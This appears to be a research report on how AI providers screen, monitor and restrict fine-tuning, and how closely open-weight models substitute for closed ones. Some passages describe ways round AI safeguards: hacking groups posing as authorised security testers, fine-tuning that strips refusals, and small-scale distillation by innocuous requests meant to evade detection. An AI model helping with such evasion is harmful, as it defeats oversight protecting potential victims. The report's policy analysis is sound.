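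This kind of test can catch harm that can't be seen in the training data, such as the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues caused by fine-tuning on innocent examples. It can also warn honest customers when their ordinary data has made the model less safe.

The tests can find only the kinds of misuse that their categories cover. Neither company lists a category specifically for hacking or for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's category for illicit advice could include both, though its example is shoplifting. Microsoft's four categories include neither, and they don't obviously cover fraud. Either company may run further checks that it doesn't describe, but if Microsoft doesn't, its tests leave out some of the misuse that worries policymakers most.

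Tests can also go wrong. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into an analysis plan. The new model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then repeated an earlier job whose model had passed, using the same data and settings, and the resulting model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem and suggested waiting a day or two before trying again. OpenAI does not bill for safety tests, and in 2025 Microsoft did not charge for training a model that failed. But a failure could still delay a customer's product launch by several days.

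### Monitoring and account bans

Customers run their fine-tuned models on the provider's computers, so the provider can keep monitoring them after release. OpenAI said in 2024 that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. Monitoring can catch what earlier tests missed, because a criminal eventually has to ask the model for help with a crime, but the model may already have helped by the time the provider notices. Monitoring also reduces honest customers' privacy, which matters to a hospital or a law firm, and the provider may mistake a researcher who studies scams for a scammer.

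A banned user loses the trained model as well as the account. Bans also make imperfect screening more useful. Suppose a provider's checks have an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each harmful job. A user who submits three harmful jobs has about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the provider closes the account after the first job it catches, the chance falls to 50 per cent, provided the user cannot get another account.

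The same rule would be very harsh on honest customers. If each job had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a firm that ran 50 jobs a year would have about a 40 per cent chance of losing its account that year. This is probably why OpenAI and Microsoft tell customers what failed and let them try again, but dishonest customers get the same information and second chance.

### Which closed models customers could train

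Providers also gate fine-tuning by choosing which models customers can tune. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, compared what each major developer allowed. The table combines the institute's entries for Google and Anthropic with information from OpenAI's and Microsoft's own documents from 2025 and 2026.

| Provider | Models customers could train | Access and checks |
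|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano; GPT-4o with images; o4-mini by reinforcement | Existing customers only from May 2026; data screening, 13-category test, monitoring |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the three GPT-4.1 models, o4-mini; GPT-5 by reinforcement | Approval for GPT-5; four-category checks of data and model, described in 2025 for GPT-4 and the GPT-4o models |
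| Google, through Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | Safety measures in place, not described in the comparison |
| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Safety measures in place, not described in the comparison |

Google and Amazon still offered fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude models in May 2026, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), an article for the software company Tessl.

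OpenAI and Anthropic did not let ordinary customers fine-tune their best models. In August 2026, the newest models that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune on example answers were the GPT-4.1 models from April 2025, while OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommended GPT-5.6 for new work. Anthropic's customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, which the Future of Life Institute describes as older and smaller. The Institute assessed Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google was the exception, since its customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model on which the Institute assessed the company.

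Which models a provider offers for fine-tuning affects how much it can achieve by refusing a customer. A fraudster whom OpenAI refused in mid-2026 could fully replace what they had lost with an open-weight model that matched GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old. A refusal from Google would have denied the same fraudster a model closer to the company's best.

Microsoft was meanwhile expanding its service. In a February 2026 post on its Foundry blog, it promised existing customers that they could keep training gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini until at least the end of September (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Anyone else had until 31 March to become a customer. According to the post, hundreds of customers had already run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. In April, Microsoft (2026) extended cheaper o4-mini training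 to more than 13 of its cloud regions.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI. Two years later the company began to close the service in three steps, which OpenAI lists on its deprecations page:

- **7 May 2026:** Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one.
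- **2 July 2026:** Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the right to create new jobs.
- **6 January 2027:** The remaining customers will no longer be able to create new jobs.

The January date still stood in October, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026).

Customers may keep using a model they have already trained until OpenAI retires its base model. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions from its API on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 just before the training deadline could use the result for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity, as it sometimes does for retired models. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only with o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for an earlier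 shutdown on 23 October 2026.

Microsoft gives its customers longer to use their fine-tuned models. As of June 2026, it planned to retire the GPT-4.1 models on 14 October, which would end training on them. Under the policy in its February post, customers could keep using their fine-tuned versions for another year.

OpenAI's stated reason for the withdrawal is commercial. Sawers quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better than earlier ones, and that prompt-based approaches are "now cheaper and faster," so fewer uses require fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention misuse, and the deprecations page gives no reason. One customer, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suggested that it was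 short of computing power.

The timetable also fits a commercial decision better than an urgent safety measure. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster than usual when it has safety concerns, but it gave active fine-tuning customers eight months. Microsoft made GPT-5 training generally available to approved customers in the month OpenAI began to close its own service. OpenAI may have had unstated reasons, but without evidence of them, the withdrawal should not count as a measure against misuse.

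OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service could still reduce misuse. From January, nobody will be able to start a harmful job there, which no screening system could guarantee. Because its dates are exact, the closure could also serve as a natural experiment. But honest customers will lose the service too. Laurie Voss of the AI company Arize, whom Sawers quotes, thinks the average AI engineer does not want to fine-tune models anyway, while a few elite companies train more than ever with their own specialists and hardware. If Voss is right, the closure will mainly hurt customers in between, who need a customised model but have no team to train one. Sawers points out that they can still train open-weight models or go to Google or Amazon.

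### How much a more thorough check catches

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, October 2025) is the most informative test of screening so far. It examines whether an AI model can investigate a fine-tuning job as a human inspector might. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, ask for a summary of the whole file, question the model before and after training, and run the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had used. It could also adapt those instructions to what it found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any score above a chosen threshold as an alarm.

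Egler and colleagues trained 13 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Eight came from harmful fine-tuning jobs of kinds described in earlier research, and all eight had got past the existing defences. The other five were harmless, though the researchers chose some that were hard to judge, such as one trained on Kashmiri and one trained on insecure code for teaching purposes. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of more than 1,400 audits. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates.

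| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 330 harmful instructions only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with ten audits pooled and reviewed | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The method in the first row is closest to a provider giving every trained model a standard test, and it caught fewer than one in five harmful jobs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Reading the data first helped because the auditor could then work out what to look for in the model. With all its tools, the auditor caught each of the eight kinds of harmful job at least some of the time.

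The false-alarm rates are much less certain than they look. Each set of tools had 100 audits of harmless models, so a rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. Those audits covered only five models, whereas a real provider sees thousands of different jobs. A single audit can also change the results greatly. In the bottom row, detection fell from 56.2 to 6.2 per cent when the researchers raised the threshold enough to clear the one harmless model that had set off the alarm.

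Pooling ten audits gave a steadier result, catching 49.4 per cent with no false alarms, but it requires at least ten times as much work per job. Egler and colleagues say that the cost of auditing must fall, and that their system needs more development before a provider could rely on it.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would affect many honest customers, because harmful jobs are probably rare. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful. An auditor with the rates in the bottom row would catch 56 of the harmful jobs but also flag 999 honest ones, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be harmful. The provider's staff could review all 1,055 flagged jobs before refusing any, which would spare most honest customers a refusal but would still delay their jobs.

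Some of the auditor's false alarms were also partly correct. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful or coherent. Its training data was harmless, so an auditor looking for bad intentions should have passed it, but one looking for unsafe models had some reason to object. A provider has to decide which it wants to catch. Warning the customer about the weakened refusals might be better than blocking the job.

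The researchers measured the 56.2 per cent detection rate only on jobs that had already got past other defences, so it is not the share of all harmful jobs that providers catch. Ordinary filters probably stop many cruder attempts. But no provider has announced that it uses an auditor like this, and without one all eight harmful jobs went through. Providers' gates may therefore stop most people who try to misuse fine-tuning, but not those who have read the research.

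Auditors will probably improve, since Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025 and the choice of model affects the results. When the auditor had the training data and could question both models, Sonnet 4 caught 20.3 per cent at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, while OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 per cent. Egler and colleagues did not use Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to deal with some of the harmful material. Hugging Face had the same difficulty when it tried to investigate its break-in. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect that a more skilled opponent could succeed.

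Other defences change the training instead of judging whether the job is harmful. Egler and colleagues mention earlier work that added safety examples to the customer's data, removed problematic examples, or suppressed unwanted concepts inside the model during training. These methods aim to keep the useful part of what the customer wanted without the harmful part. They could be fairer to honest customers, who would get a working model instead of a refusal. However, the provider might never learn that someone had attempted a harmful job.

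### The figures that providers do not publish

No provider appears to publish how many fine-tuning jobs it refuses, how many of those refusals are mistakes, or what refused customers do next. OpenAI and Microsoft explain their checks in some detail but don't include this information. The forum complaints show that some customers dispute refusals, but people rarely post about jobs that went smoothly, so the complaints can't show how common disputed refusals are.

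A count of refusals would be the easiest figure to produce. Microsoft said in 2025 that its service logged only the final verdict on each model and did not store training data for the evaluation. It could add up those verdicts but would have trouble checking how many were wrong, because the privacy protection that customers want also removes the evidence. A provider could get around this by asking customers who appeal for permission to examine their data, and publishing how often it reversed a decision.

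After refusing a fine-tuning request, a provider can see whether the customer edits the file and resubmits it, goes back to prompting the ordinary model, or stops using the account. It cannot see whether the customer downloads an open-weight model, so even complete records from every closed provider would not include switches to open-weight models.

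## How close open-weight models are as substitutes

By mid-2026, the best open-weight models were more capable than any closed model known to be available to ordinary customers for fine-tuning. They were about three to eight months behind the best closed models, depending on the subject and who measured the gap. Switching to an open-weight model takes computing power and some skill, but hosting companies sell the computing power and reduce the skill needed.

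### How researchers calculate the lag

To measure capability lag, researchers take the score of the best open-weight model and find the first day on which a closed model scored at least as high. If *O*(*t*) is the best open-weight score on day *t*, and *C*(*τ*) is the best closed score on day *τ*, the lag is

$$L(t) = t - \min\{\tau : C(\tau) \ge O(t)\}$$

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this method to an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was the leading open-weight model, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. A lag measured on release day will therefore make open models look closer than an average over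 several months would.

Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on 3 December, scored 368. The 93-day lag is based on past results, so it does not mean that an open model will reach that score by March. The method also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, which is reasonable for a study of fine-tuning restrictions because customers could not have fine-tuned them.

### How far behind the best closed models

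Three organisations have published most of the measurements. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity version of that index. AISI, the British institute, runs its own hacking tests. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* in July 2026. An earlier CAISI result, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, comes from the website Signal and Syntax.

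| Source and date | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026, via Signal and Syntax | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
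| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, and the average gap on its index rose from about seven points to eight. These increases are weak evidence of a widening gap, because the lag varies widely between releases. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. If the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as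 long.

Open models are probably further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks put them four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers train on the public questions, either deliberately or because they fail to filter them out. Testers also often run open models through outside companies that may set them up badly, which might contribute to the difference.

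CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. It still found a much wider gap on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Mantell and Stewart (2026) similarly report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch gave models tasks from its own work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the best closed models handled well.

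### The gap in hacking

The most detailed measurements are for hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from some a technically minded beginner could solve to some requiring more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. The best known of these tests is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In these network attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

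AISI lists several other limits. It did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results apply only to hacking.

In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. The results in UK AISI / CAISI (2026) show how a lag of a few months can hide a large difference in what an attacker can do:

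| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks completed | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

An attacker can make up for some of the lower success rate by trying again. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At 65 per cent per attempt, three are enough. Repeated attempts on a real network would give defenders more chances to notice, but an attacker with many poorly defended targets could accept that risk. More attempts would not have helped with the browser flaws if Kimi K3 lacked the necessary skill.

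*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported in September that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but independent results support the finding. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on its cyber index, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models in October. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six versions, for roughly $1,000 of computing each.

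Longer operations remain harder. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every model with a public result on the firm's scenario test had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer.

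All these comparisons understate how useful open models are to criminals. CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards turned off, to measure the most they could do. A criminal who prompts the public version has to get past those safeguards. GLM-5.2 never refused any of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks. If the closed model would usually refuse someone's requests, an open model that is six months behind may be more capable for that person.

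### The lack of a figure for biology

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of the lag for biology. GLM-5.2 came close to three leading American models on CAISI's science tests, which mix biology with physics and chemistry. It scored 74.5 per cent on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level problems, against 79 to 83 per cent for the American models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, it scored 91 per cent against their 91 to 96 per cent.

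According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first matched experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024. If open models were less than a year behind in these subjects too, they passed that level in 2025. But answering written questions is much easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work, and open models' lag in giving practical help could be longer or shorter.

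When CAISI asked sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI graded willingness and detail but not accuracy, so the results are evidence about the model's refusals, not its knowledge.

### The best closed model that customers can fine-tune

Customers could not fine-tune the best closed models, so the gap between those and open-weight models does not measure what a refused customer loses. The table instead compares open-weight models with the closed models that customers could fine-tune, using the May 2026 version of Epoch's index. The range shows the uncertainty in each score.

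| Model | Who could fine-tune it | Released | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI and Microsoft customers | April 2025 | 137.6 | 135.1–142.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google customers | June 2025 | 146.7 | 143.8–153.4 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI and Microsoft customers, by reinforcement only | April 2025 | 146.9 | 143.7–153.6 |
| GPT-5 | Approved Microsoft customers, by reinforcement only | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
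| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | Anyone | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Anyone | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Anyone | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

GPT-4.1 was the best model that OpenAI's customers could train on example answers, and a better open-weight model came out about six weeks after it. An open model has therefore been the more capable choice for that kind of training almost since GPT-4.1 appeared. Open models took about nine months to overtake o4-mini and seven to overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score differences are small and the ranges overlap, so the May scores alone do not establish which models are more capable.

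Later results put open-weight models ahead of every closed model in the table. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which scores 153.7 on Epoch's index. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index that Raschka used. Fable 5.1 scores 166 on Epoch's index, 16 points above GPT-5. The two indexes use different tests, but their results would have to differ enormously for Kimi K3.1 Pro to rank below GPT-5. The list of Google's models dates from late 2025, and Google may have added newer ones since, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, its leading model in February 2026, scored 156.6, which is also below Fable 5.1.

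A customer refused by one of these services can thus switch to a more capable model. In the earlier example, misusers give up if the drawbacks of switching outweigh what they stand to gain. Switching no longer means using a weaker model, so only inconvenience, expense and lack of knowledge can still deter them. A well-informed criminal who wants to train the strongest model available would not apply to OpenAI at all. People who do apply probably want an easy service or don't know about the alternatives, and a refusal is most likely to stop them.

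Withholding the best closed models from fine-tuning prevents more harm than screening fine-tuning jobs on old ones. If Anthropic let anyone train Fable 5.2 without checks, a misuser would gain a model 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. In hacking, the best closed models led GLM-5.3 by 11 points on Epoch's index in October. If open-weight models have long since overtaken a closed model, the company that owns it could reopen fine-tuning without adding much to what misusers can already do. That would help lawful customers, though the company would still need basic checks.

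Epoch tests models as their developers release them, so its scores don't show how the models compare after fine-tuning. A lower-scoring model might still learn a particular task better. Open models have an advantage here because their users can choose any training method, not just the settings a provider offers. A fair test would fine-tune an open and a closed model on the same data and compare them on the task someone intended to misuse them for.

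### Hardware, running costs and skill

Few people could run Kimi K3 at home, since it has 2.8 trillion weights (Park 2026, *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). At four bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of ten H200s, one of the types of data-centre processor that CAISI rented to run GLM-5.2. Fine-tuning needs more memory, even with methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights.

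Someone who will only use their own machine has to accept a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. If that still holds, a home user in late 2026 can fine-tune a model about as capable as the leading models of late 2025. That lag would be a serious handicap for breaking into a well-defended network, but the model would be no less capable than GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025.

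Running an open model is often cheaper than using a closed one. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt at a simulated network attack | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One short task that both models always solve | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

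AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also weaker than its price suggests, since it did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated network. But $85 would pay for 71 attempts with it, which suits anyone who needs only an occasional success.

Skill is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2023, because a general AI model can write the training script and explain the errors. Data may be no obstacle for a customer whom a provider has just refused, because that customer has already prepared a file of example conversations and can use it with an open model after little or no conversion. People who have not yet collected their data face a real delay, but they would have had to do the same work for the closed model.

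### Companies that fine-tune open models for others

Hosting companies such as Together AI remove most of the remaining difficulty of fine-tuning open-weight models, and Thinking Machines offers a similar service called Tinker. Because the training runs on their machines, these companies can check the customer, the data and the trained model much as OpenAI does.

However, a host that lets customers download the trained weights can't monitor them afterwards, so unlike OpenAI it has to catch a harmful job before handing over the result. This is a serious weakness, because the best published auditor caught only a little over half of a set of difficult harmful jobs before anyone used the models.

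A strict host would lose some customers to a laxer one, just as a strict closed provider does. No public test appears to have measured how many harmful jobs these hosts let through.

### Safeguards built into open weights

A developer can try to make an open model less useful for harm before publishing it. Training a model to refuse is the most common approach and the easiest to undo. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 this kind of training and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, so these protect only Z.ai's own service. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques, without fine-tuning, to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

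Developers can filter a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals will not reveal knowledge of it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. The effect seems to last best when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering. Filtering out toxic language or a narrow scientific topic has had less durable results, and one attempt failed on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering, which developers seldom publish.

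One method of filtering training data used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also threw out many harmless documents. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking than to biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filter that stopped a model from finding software flaws would also stop it from helping to fix them. A user who has the missing documents can also fine-tune the model on them. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't know what the model lacks or cannot obtain it.

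Researchers are also working on tamper-resistant training, which aims to make a model harder to retrain for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues treat it as an additional defence and an unsolved problem. It could make open models poorer substitutes if it raised the cost of the data and computing needed for retraining from a few dollars to many thousands. That would stop a casual fraudster but not a well-funded group.

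### Delayed and withheld releases

Developers can also withhold the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, called it the first known case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for a delay. After the delay, Z.ai published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Two weeks adds little to a six-month lag, though it may have helped the partners repair some flaws before the release.

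Withholding one developer's model also has a limited effect while other developers keep releasing theirs. *Red Lines*, a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable systems with open weights (*Red Lines* (2026)). By Raschka's figures, if Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo would still have been available on 3 December, 177 days behind the closed frontier compared with Kimi's 93. Withholding Kimi, the best open model, would therefore have lengthened the lag by at most 84 days, and by less if another open model scored between the two. A longer delay would require several developers in different countries to withhold their models at the same time.

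### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a closed model's answers, could make open models better substitutes. It requires only ordinary access to the closed model, so restrictions on fine-tuning don't prevent it. Amodei has called for measures against industrial-scale distillation, partly to keep open models' lag behind closed ones from shrinking.

Distillation copies some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at building exploits. That would make sense if the closed models refused to produce exploits, since their answers would then contain little for another model to learn from on that subject. Refusals would then protect against misuse in two ways, by denying help to the person asking and by keeping dangerous skills out of the models that others train on the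 answers.

The evidence for this is mixed. Epoch found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, as the idea predicts, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3's rapid progress in hacking also suggests that developers of open-weight models can give their models this skill in other ways.

Individuals can use the same technique on a small scale. Someone whose fine-tuning job was refused could ask the closed model for a few thousand harmless-looking answers in the style or speciality they need, then train an open model on them. If a scammer asked for convincing business letters, each request would look innocent, and the provider would have to notice the pattern across many requests to stop it.

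## Which models people who misuse AI choose

Open-weight models were good enough for many attacks by late 2026, but most of the attackers whose tools researchers have identified were still using closed models. They got access by lying about their purpose, buying from unauthorised resellers or stealing other customers' accounts. Several combined closed and open models, and at least one skilled hacker apparently relied on an open one. No public case clearly shows someone switching to an open-weight model after a closed provider banned them. People who misuse AI to make sexual imagery, however, mostly use open models. This is also the only kind of misuse with much evidence about fine-tuning, since nearly everything known about the others concerns prompting.

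### What attackers left on their own servers

The clearest evidence of which models attackers choose comes from a study by the security company CrowdStrike, which WIRED reported in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises the findings. Four hacking groups, active between May and August, had left the servers that ran their AI systems open to the internet, so CrowdStrike could see which models they were using. Most were versions of Claude, and the rest were DeepSeek's open-weight models.

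| Language of the group | Models named | Known victims |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8, also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat | Government bodies in Brazil and Colombia |
| Spanish and English | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least 15 organisations, in a campaign against Argentine health care |
| Russian | Not listed separately | Several, apparently for money |
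| Indonesian | Not listed separately | Indonesian and Bangladeshi government sites and some private organisations |

All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be running authorised security tests. An attacker who can get past a closed model's safeguards has little reason to replace the model. The groups also switched between models to exploit differences in what each would refuse. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told WIRED that safeguards vary even among one company's models.

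The four groups nearly always used older models, which cost less. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of them had only simple software for directing their models and still broke into numerous organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that the budget for running the model is the main limit on expanding such a campaign, and engineering skill matters less. If so, some attackers will move to open models because they are cheap, regardless of what closed providers refuse to allow.

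These four may not be typical, because hackers who leave their servers open are careless. A more careful group running an open model on private machines would be much harder to find. CrowdStrike also sells protection against attacks, so it has a reason to publicise alarming cases, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the use of one model over another.

CrowdStrike later investigated a more skilled attacker who apparently chose an open-weight model. *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (Johnson, 2026) describes how one person broke into a logistics company and two insurers between 4 and 9 October 2026, probably through the same flaw in their sign-on software. The attacker guided the AI closely and improved the method after each break-in. In the third, stealing passwords and security keys from the company's network took 74 minutes. CrowdStrike judged, with moderate confidence,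 that the model was a custom version of GLM, a Chinese open-weight family. "Custom" could mean that the attacker had fine-tuned the model, used an uncensored version made by someone else, or given an ordinary copy special instructions.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers," which sell access to closed models. It gave no figures for how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

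The NCSC drew on incidents reported by organisations in several sectors. A victim's records usually show what an intruder did on the network, but seldom which model directed the attack. The agency probably learned about the models in other ways, since NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains that its formal assessments also use classified intelligence and information from industry. Its account may still miss the more careful attackers, because the hacking software it describes is easy to detect. An earlier NCSC assessment judged it almost certain that most groups, other than the most capable states, would concentrate on using or adapting commercial and open-source models.

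### What closed providers see

Companies that run closed models can read their users' requests, so they often know more about an operation than an outside investigator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes dozens of accounts and networks that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Their operators included spies, extortionists, propagandists and weapons developers.

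These cases cannot establish how many misusers prefer closed models. Suppose 100 attackers use Claude and another 100 use open models on their own machines. If Anthropic catches 30 of the first group, it can report 30 cases of closed-model misuse and none involving only open models. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases, which are not typical.

The report is better evidence of how much trouble people will go to to use a closed model. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but staff of Iranian propaganda bodies got around the block with foreign phone numbers and services that hid their location. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. State-backed groups also chose Claude when they could have downloaded an open model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), for example, describes a Chinese state-sponsored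 group that the company detected in September 2025.

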